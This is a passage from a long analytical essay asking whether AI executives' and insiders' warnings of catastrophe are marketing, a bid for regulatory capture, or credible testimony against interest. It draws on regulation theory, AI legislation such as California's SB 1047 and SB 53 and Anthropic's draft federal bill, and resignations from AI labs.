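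Neither comparison isolates the effect of the warnings, because between September and November the stock market also fell and Anthropic reported slower growth. Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the disappointing revenue figures alone had reduced the company's expected value by about 4 per cent. Anthropic also faced political pressure that no executive would seek from an advertising campaign. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei that the risks needed more scrutiny, and the investor David Sacks, a supporter of faster AI development, wanted the sale halted until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims.

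Even investors who aren't impressed by warnings of extinction may have a reason to ignore them. If AI kills everyone, people who bought Anthropic shares will be no worse off than people who didn't, and if all goes well the shares may be very valuable. A shareholder who thinks only of money should worry more about a smaller catastrophe, such as a botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, because people would still be alive to sue. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover such an incident.

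There is even less evidence about customers. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, more slowly than before. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to unpopular models, a problem with how long the company keeps customers' data, and strong competition from OpenAI. These causes have little to do with extinction, and September's warnings came too late in the quarter to affect its revenue much.

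Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in which millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Serazio calls AI a deeply unpopular technology and thinks companies must work hard to make people accept it in their daily lives. Fear might make some people more curious to try AI and others less willing to let their children use it, but we can't tell from viral posts which group is larger.

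Investors' reactions to warnings, at least, will soon be easier to study. Until November, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a public share price, so outsiders relied on occasional private valuations and betting websites. Anthropic's shares now trade daily. If Amodei publishes another warning when there is no other news about the company, anyone can see whether the share price rises or falls.

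## Are the warnings a bid for favourable regulation?

An AI company could profit from warning of catastrophe even if no investor or customer noticed. Frightened legislators might pass rules that a large developer can afford to follow and a small one can't, leaving the large developer with fewer competitors. People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually mean something like this.

### Why an industry might want rules

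The Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He thought a politically powerful industry would rather have a barrier against newcomers than a cash subsidy, because newcomers would share the cash. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938. Railways used regulation against competition from trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

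Stigler admitted exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but a ProMarket retrospective fifty years later still listed overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. Some of his own evidence also complicates the usual view that regulation favours big companies over small ones. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, so regulation can favour them too.

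Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how businesses and moral campaigners can end up supporting the same regulation. When he went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected businesses to oppose the expensive ones, but found that some businesses were afraid he would get rid of them. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support the laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because people who want alcohol then have to buy it from bootleggers. Politicians can please both groups while talking only about the Baptists' reasons.

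In the AI version, the Baptists are people who fear a catastrophe and the bootleggers are companies that would benefit if the law hampered their rivals. Yandle's theory explains how laws get passed but doesn't address whether the Baptists are right about drink. In the theory, the two groups are also different people, whereas the head of an AI company could both fear a catastrophe and benefit from a law that hampers rivals.

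### How a licence could keep rivals out

If testing, outside audits and lawyers cost every licensed developer 20 million dollars a year, a company with revenue of 20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a startup with revenue of 40 million would spend half. According to a summary in Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman sees this pattern in other industries. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe much more easily than small innovators can, and many smaller American banks closed after the financial reforms of 2010. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

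Open-weight developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computer. If a licence required these developers to monitor how people use the model, or to switch off every copy in an emergency, they could not comply however much they spent, because they don't control the copies. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers could meet either requirement fairly cheaply.

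Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies, or by requiring developers to switch off only the copies they control. Whether a law protects the largest developers therefore depends on its details, and a company's general call for regulation is weak evidence of which details it wants.

Even opponents of AI regulation disagree about how likely companies are to seek protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central regulator, but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It points to lawyers, teachers, health companies and others who might use a regulator to protect themselves from AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives more weight to the risk from developers, arguing that legislators who know they don't understand AI will ask for advice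 from the large companies that do.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people diagnose capture much too easily. They count industry influence as capture only if it steers regulation away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that could be shown to be mistaken, and show that policy moved away from that interest and that the industry deliberately did enough to have plausibly caused part of the move.

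A motive is not enough to show that the warnings are a bid for favourable regulation. If a father and son quarrel a few days before the father is murdered, the police have reason to suspect the son but not enough evidence to charge him. Showing that a company benefits is not enough either, since almost any regulation leaves somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because companies seldom write down that they are trying to harm the public.

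They also describe "corrosive capture", in which an industry weakens the rules instead of using them against competitors. One method is preemption, where a national law or agency overrides stricter state laws. They think most of the plausible cases of capture in recent decades were corrosive, whereas Stigler worried mainly about barriers to entry.

A company that wants strict rules to keep out competitors has a reason to frighten legislators with warnings of catastrophe, but one that wants weak rules would normally do better to reassure them.

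### Licences, open models and a summit

On 16 May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, warned that burdensome rules could keep out small companies while achieving little else.

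Altman's proposal fits the capture theory well, because a licence is the kind of barrier Stigler described and OpenAI was then the best-known company in the field. It also fits sincere concern, since someone who feared that a careless developer could cause a catastrophe would want a way to stop that developer. Altman also asked the senators not to burden small companies or open-source projects, which he would have been less likely to do if he were trying to shut them out.

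Two years later, he reversed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state AI laws. The company was by then much larger and had more to protect, so if licences had been a way to protect it, he should have wanted them more. More likely, he never wanted them very much, or he stopped wanting them once Washington had turned against regulation.

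In October 2023, just before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Andrew Ng, who had co-founded the research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for damaging laws. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He predicted that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI.

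Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He thought governments should start discussing very powerful AI well before it arrived.

Hinton's reply refutes the idea that the fear comes only from companies that want to sell something. It does not rule out the narrower claim that some companies use a fear that others hold honestly, which Yandle's theory predicts. Hassabis's denial is very weak evidence, because he would have denied it whether or not it was true.

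The accusers had interests too. Meta gave away its models' weights, so it stood to lose from rules against doing so, and Ng invested in AI startups. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), question the sincerity of some accusations of capture and include LeCun's among their examples. But doubts about LeCun's motives don't show that he was wrong. His prediction about a handful of companies could come true even if everyone who warned of extinction was sincere, since a well-intentioned licensing law might have the same effect on competition as a cynical one.

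### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay admitting that he was deeply afraid of what AI was becoming. David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups.

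Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers, and that it therefore made no sense to harm them.

Amodei had the stronger argument on startups, because a law that exempts small companies is a poor way to keep them small. But a company can also use regulation against competitors of its own size, which his answer did not address. SB 53 required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such a plan, and when it endorsed the bill it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers were already doing. The law therefore required very little change from Anthropic, and could have required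 more from a rival that had done less.

This is a real advantage, but it falls far short of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Sacks did not explain why making a large AI company publish its safety plans was against the public interest. He could have argued that the paperwork slows useful technology for no benefit, but then he would have needed to show that the danger was slight. Calling Anthropic's warnings a strategy was supposed to settle that question.

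### What companies did when somebody wrote a bill

Executives risk little by calling for regulation in general. Their reaction to a particular bill is better evidence of what they want, because the bill might pass.

OpenAI's record in Europe mostly fits resistance to regulation. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to weaken parts of the AI Act. It argued that a general system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, so the strictest duties should not automatically apply to it. In May 2023, shortly after asking American senators to require licences, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took this back. Supporting one set of rules and opposing the other may not have been hypocritical, since OpenAI could reasonably have thought that the European draft covered the wrong things. But its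 conduct in Europe doesn't look like an attempt to use regulation as a barrier to competitors.

The best test came in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Hardly any startup could afford to train such a model, but startup investors still opposed the bill, partly because they thought it would discourage large companies from giving their models away.

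The California bill gave the largest developers a chance to support an expensive law that could hold off competitors, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules, and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his own company. Anthropic at first asked for changes, including the removal of a proposed state agency and of some powers to punish companies before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of these changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

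OpenAI's opposition is consistent with resistance to regulation. Anthropic is harder to classify. It accepted legal duties that most of its competitors were fighting, which suggests some sincere concern, but it first asked for weaker enforcement. A company might do this because it feared catastrophe but thought the original bill was badly designed or would never pass, or because it wanted credit for supporting regulation while keeping that regulation light.

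California passed SB 53 in 2025, leaving out most of what developers had disliked in SB 1047. OpenAI did not campaign against SB 53 as it had against the earlier bill, but it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to European or federal rules. This would have spared OpenAI from doing the same work twice, so the request fits ordinary resistance to regulatory costs. California passed two more laws in 2026. According to IAPP, one of them sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029, but neither includes the "kill switch" that SB 1047 would have required. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern in several states up to June 2026, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

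This result suits the large developers, and it may be a case of weak capture, in which an industry makes a law less useful to the public but still better than no law. It may also be how legislatures usually behave when nobody is sure what will work. Evidence of capture would have to show that the stricter bills were better and that the industry's lobbying defeated them.

### Money for elections

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. The group said it had raised more than $125 million by the end of that year. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were among its biggest donors, though they gave as individuals and not on the company's behalf. The group named Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, as the first candidate it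 would oppose. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups, which support candidates friendly to the industry.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. A committee connected to that group then bought advertising supporting Bores.

The larger sums clearly fit resistance to regulation. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders talk about losing control of AI in order to obtain strict laws, since one of those leaders was paying to defeat the people who write such laws. Anthropic's donation fits both sincere concern and a wish for rules that suit Anthropic. It is weak as a costly signal because the company announced 30 billion dollars of new investment, about 1,500 times as much, in the same week.

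### Anthropic's draft bill

By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft federal law that would require independent safety audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Semafor reported that the draft would also, for three years, override state laws on the development of AI models. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal plan for AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override. The two representatives introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

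That June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one (American Bazaar, 2026). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices, and many people who had supported the company's calls for regulation were appalled.

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than a billion dollars in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that these thresholds match California's. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

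*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. Bullock warned that they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would also require the court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

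Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would not let the Commerce Department set or update safety standards. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research.

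This is the closest thing in the record to an attempt at corrosive capture. Anthropic wrote the text and took it to legislators, and in several respects it would have made a dangerous model harder to stop. But nobody had enacted it, so no capture had occurred. Critics also disagree with Anthropic about what the public interest requires, and the company could argue that a court should check a government that wants to ban a product.

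Anthropic had particular reason to want that check because the administration had already punished it more than once. Hashim described the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious government. That explanation is plausible, but a clause that protects the company can also weaken the law.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, said that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. According to Cimino, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the draft put proposals the company had been making for months into legal language, but did not include everything it wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about slowing AI development were too new to draft as law. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill tells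 legislators what it will settle for, and that Anthropic was still offering this one as late as September, the month of Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents.

Amodei went further in early December, in a post that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He conceded that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill, and that it would have overridden too much state law. He now wanted federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He also promised to support mandatory tests and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and powers to delay a dangerous model. The promise will be easy to check once Congress votes on a bill with these measures.

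One of his proposals would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, although it is also delaying part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. A company that feared a race would behave like this, because it would fall behind if it slowed down a lot and its competitors did not. But a company that wanted to protect its lead might propose the same law. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading when Amodei announced the plan. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors apparently did not expect the plan to do the company serious harm.

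In October, Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, that senators from both parties had nearly agreed on an AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. That is a lot of power for one company to have over a law meant to restrain it, whether it was asking for a stricter bill or a looser one.

### What people who watch the lobbying think

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what capture of American AI policy would look like and how companies were trying to bring it about.

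Most of the experts feared that the industry would obtain weak regulation or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to be building barriers around them. The other thought such barriers made no sense when training a single model could cost a billion dollars, presumably because that cost already keeps most competitors out.

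Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up as an important method in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct lobbying came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. The status of AI executives, whom politicians like to be seen with, came up in seven, as did the media. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American policy.

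When asked why a company might support regulation, they gave several answers. One thought some companies really wanted to protect the public. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies like to have their existing practices written into law, so that they face no new costs while their competitors have to catch up. That suggestion fits SB 53 rather well, though it was made more than a year before California passed the law.

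Seventeen interviews can't establish how often companies do any of these things, and early 2024 is a long time ago in AI policy. But more recent work also suggests that the industry mostly uses political arguments other than extinction. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues identified 249 instances of the industry using methods of regulatory capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires something else. They are severe critics of the industry and would have had good reason to report it if companies had relied mostly on fear of extinction.

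If AI companies mainly want weak laws, their warnings look more like testimony against interest, because the warnings help create demand for strict laws. But warnings could also help a company get a weak law. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. The commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, Olney wrote, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". An AI company might likewise warn of disaster, earn a reputation for responsibility, and then help write a law that does very little.

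Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney's letter shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted, not that the commission did what the railways wanted. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because Olney was advising a railway on how to live with a public demand that already existed. Before 2023, very few voters were demanding protection from superhuman machines, and a company that wanted to be left alone had no obvious reason to suggest the idea to them.

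### Two models withdrawn

On 12 June 2026, two days after Anthropic urged Congress to require independent tests, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic returned them to the market on 1 July. In October, a Lawfare analysis concluded that the government had in effect begun to license AI models, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

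Anthropic thus lost the use of its best products for nearly three weeks, at least partly because officials thought them dangerous. According to Bullock, officials in Washington who had spent months dismissing the risks of AI began to take them seriously after Anthropic announced in April what its Mythos model could do to computer systems. If Anthropic made the announcement to obtain helpful regulation, the attempt failed badly.

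The withdrawal is weaker evidence about what Anthropic believed in April, because the company may not have expected it. The administration had also been quarrelling with Anthropic since February over military uses of its models, so it might have treated a friendlier company more gently. OpenAI only had to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

By the time Amodei gave his warnings in September, he knew that the government could take Anthropic's products off the market, because it had recently done so. He still told the Security Council that AI could endanger humanity as a whole. He may have judged that another order was unlikely, or that a clear law would protect Anthropic better than the goodwill of officials. But it would be wrong to treat the regulatory effects of a warning as purely beneficial to Anthropic when they had just harmed it.

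### When the danger was real and the company gained

DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, the gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. After chemists suggested in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, the company resisted regulation for years. In 1986 it supported international limits, which governments agreed on in Montreal the following year. In 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs.

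James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont's commercial interests help to explain the change. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with low profits, and DuPont was well placed to sell the more expensive replacements. Customers had little reason to switch until the law required it.

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported the 2009 law that gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. The law restricted advertising and made it harder to introduce new cigarettes, which favoured a company that already sold about half the cigarettes in the country. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also supported the bill, so it had the backing of both Baptists and bootleggers, in Yandle's terms.

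A large company stood to gain from regulation of CFCs, and another from regulation of cigarettes, but CFCs were destroying the ozone layer and cigarettes do kill people. Anyone who concluded from the companies' interest that the dangers were invented would have been wrong in both cases.

These cases do not make the AI warnings any more likely to be true, since they are useful examples only because we know the dangers were real. Producers have also profited from false alarms. In the 1880s, American dairy farmers told Congress that margarine was unwholesome, and Congress taxed it. Unlike AI developers, though, the farmers did not include their own product in the warning.

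DuPont and Philip Morris also accepted regulation only after other people had established the danger. Doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer more than fifty years before the tobacco law, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Someone deciding in 1986 what to believe about CFCs could have relied on those measurements and ignored DuPont completely.

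## What do warnings from people who gave up money or position add?

Company heads who warn of catastrophe keep their jobs and their shares, so it is hard to prove that they lose anything by warning. A few other insiders have left their jobs, and at least two gave up shares or expected to lose them. Their warnings come closer to testimony against interest, though how close depends on what each gave up, kept and gained.

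### Hinton's retirement

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023, after ten years there. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google, which he said had acted responsibly. He also told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work.

Geoffrey Hinton gave up a prestigious post and his future pay from Google. He kept his earlier earnings, including his share of the $44 million Google paid in 2013 for a company he had formed with two of his students. He was 75 and told the BBC it was time to retire anyway, so he gave up far less than someone in mid-career would have. His warnings also reached a much larger audience after he left. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024, but for research he had done decades earlier.

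The better reason to take Hinton seriously is that he changed his mind. He had thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but by 2023 he no longer did. Few people want to conclude at 75 that their life's work may have been a mistake. But warning that his invention could end the world also flatters him somewhat, because it implies that he invented something enormous. By September 2026 he was telling the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

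### Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign exit papers promising never to criticise it. He refused, although he stood to lose equity he had already earned. He estimated that this equity was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and the New York Times put it at roughly 1.7 million dollars.

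In May, Vox reported on the exit papers, and Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI announced that it would not take back anyone's earned equity and released most former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. OpenAI's valuation has since risen several-fold, so he may well be richer now than when he refused to sign.

That outcome hardly weakens the evidence, because when Kokotajlo refused, he had every reason to think that the money was gone. He does very well on the first three of the four questions for judging whether a warning is testimony against interest, because he expected a large net loss, knew about it in advance, and could have avoided it by keeping quiet. Someone who thought of AI as an ordinary product would have made the same choice only if they valued the right to criticize OpenAI at 1.7 million dollars or more.

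Some people will refuse to sign a gag clause on principle. Kokotajlo gave up money to keep the freedom to criticise his employer, and his refusal alone does not show what he wanted to say. But he soon made that public, telling the New York Times in June 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70 per cent.

The fourth question, whether he was in a position to know, is harder to answer. He had worked at OpenAI and had a good reputation as a forecaster, but his 70 per cent estimate was still a judgment about machines that did not exist. After leaving, he founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, made him far better known than he had been at OpenAI.

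### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. The letter listed risks from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. It said that AI companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much because they cover illegal acts and most of these risks were not yet regulated. It asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

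Six of the signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Signing anonymously is less risky than signing publicly, so it is a weaker signal. But the four presumably hid their names because they thought speaking openly would hurt them. That is some evidence against the idea that AI companies are pleased when their employees talk about catastrophe. The letter is weak evidence about extinction, which it mentions only once, in a list. Most of it is about how companies should treat their employees, so employees would benefit if its proposals were adopted.

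### Coxon's four months

Jacob Coxon was a researcher in pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees there keep no shares if they leave before six months, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her.

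Mills gives no figure for the shares, but Anthropic was already planning to sell shares to the public, and Coxon would have owned some if he had waited two more months. Someone who wanted attention and had no real fear could have waited and had both the attention and the shares.

Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, so he stood to gain from his own warning if talk of extinction makes AI companies more valuable. But the software blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that Coxon also wrote that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving AI models. Such a ban seems unlikely to help OpenAI's investors.

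Critics focused on how briefly Coxon had been at Anthropic. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, points out in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that Coxon had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus thinks false accounts of Coxon's time at Anthropic may come from an inaccurate profile written by AI.

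Even four months is a short time to judge a company. Coxon told Mills that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. That admission helps the employer he was denouncing and makes his own story less dramatic, which is a reason to trust the rest of his account.

### Robinson's launch reports

The public knows less about what David Robinson gave up, but he had watched his employer for longer. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026, he announced that he had left and wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

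His main argument concerns iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures.

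Robinson does not seem to have claimed that he gave up any shares, and after so long much of his equity had probably vested. He lost a senior job, but he also reached a national audience a week after the essay, when NPR broadcast the interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026).

Robinson's sacrifice was probably smaller than the one Kokotajlo expected to make, but his knowledge was better suited to his claim. He was describing how OpenAI prepares its launches, which had been his job, and a court that wanted first-hand knowledge would prefer that to a forecast. However, a company can be careless about its launches without being on the way to killing everyone, so a listener who accepts all of Robinson's complaint still has to work out how bad the failures could get.

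### Hubinger stays

Evan Hubinger, who answered Coxon within hours, had given up nothing and was still leading alignment science at Anthropic. He gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger's statement that the main problem is unsolved could have annoyed his employer and reduced the value of any shares he holds. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and was saying that week that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. But Anthropic has always employed people who talk like this, and four days later Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. Hubinger could probably guess that he would not lose his job. He also runs a research team, and a team working on an unsolved problem has a better claim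 to money and staff than one whose problem is solved. On the first question, whether the statement harmed him, it is therefore doubtful as testimony against interest.

He does better on the others. He almost certainly knew of the risk to the share sale, and he spoke voluntarily. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described the statement as on the record and unprompted. Few people are better placed to say whether Anthropic has a plan for alignment, but his 10 per cent is a personal estimate about a much larger question. His remark about the plan is therefore better evidence than the number, which is what the newspapers mostly repeated.

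Hubinger and Coxon agree about the danger but disagree about whether a worried person should work at Anthropic. Someone who resigns over the danger therefore believes both that AI is dangerous and that staying does not help. Someone who holds only the first belief may stay in good conscience, so when most employees who say they are worried keep their jobs, that is weak evidence that they are pretending.

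Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do it once the share sale brought in billions. His offer is weak evidence that he means it, because nobody can take him up on it. But keeping his shares doesn't make him a hypocrite, because destroying them would not make humanity 1 per cent safer, and he did not say he would do it for nothing.

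On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio sided with Coxon in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio gave up nothing by writing it, since he works at a university and leads a safety research nonprofit that could hire some of the people who follow his advice. If many do, later resignations will be harder to interpret, because leaving on a respected figure's advice will earn more approval than leaving did when Kokotajlo resigned. The companies will also have fewer people like Hubinger, who can report from the inside that there is no plan.

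### What Coxon could testify to

Marcus is a useful judge of Coxon because he thinks the prediction is absurd. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), written the night the posts appeared, he called the posts a plausible first-hand view of how people think at two leading companies, but said that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon. Two days later, Marcus accepted that Coxon, after three years at the two companies, could testify to what many colleagues believe. He saw less reason to think that Coxon or his colleagues knew much about the world beyond their technical field, including how wars go, which matters if the prediction is of a war between people and machines.

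Coxon's claim about what colleagues believe had good support. Hubinger confirmed it in the first person. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called his view a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, saying he did not know what probability he would give to literal extinction. People who disagreed with Coxon had less reason to reply, so we can't judge from the replies how common the belief is, but they do show that it exists in all three companies.

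Coxon also claimed that many executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, this seriously weakens the theory that the warnings are advertising, because an executive who used fear to sell would sound more frightened in public than in private. But he is only one witness, and the executives are unlikely to make those conversations public.

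None of this testimony establishes a date for extinction. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, points out that to predict extinction by 2030, a forecaster must argue that dangerous abilities will arrive by then, that somebody will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards and that they will eliminate humanity. A pretraining researcher can say a good deal about the first step, but his view of the last is worth about as much as that of any other thoughtful person who has read the arguments.

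### What leavers gain

People who resign with a warning can gain attention, a new post, or admiration from people who share their fears. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security researcher Nathan Hamiel (2026) describes a kind of audience capture in which people who predict doom make more such predictions because it gets them noticed. Marcus calls "Doomers" fabulous at getting publicity and thinks they have raised close to a billion dollars. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, and he was on CNN the day after he wrote it.

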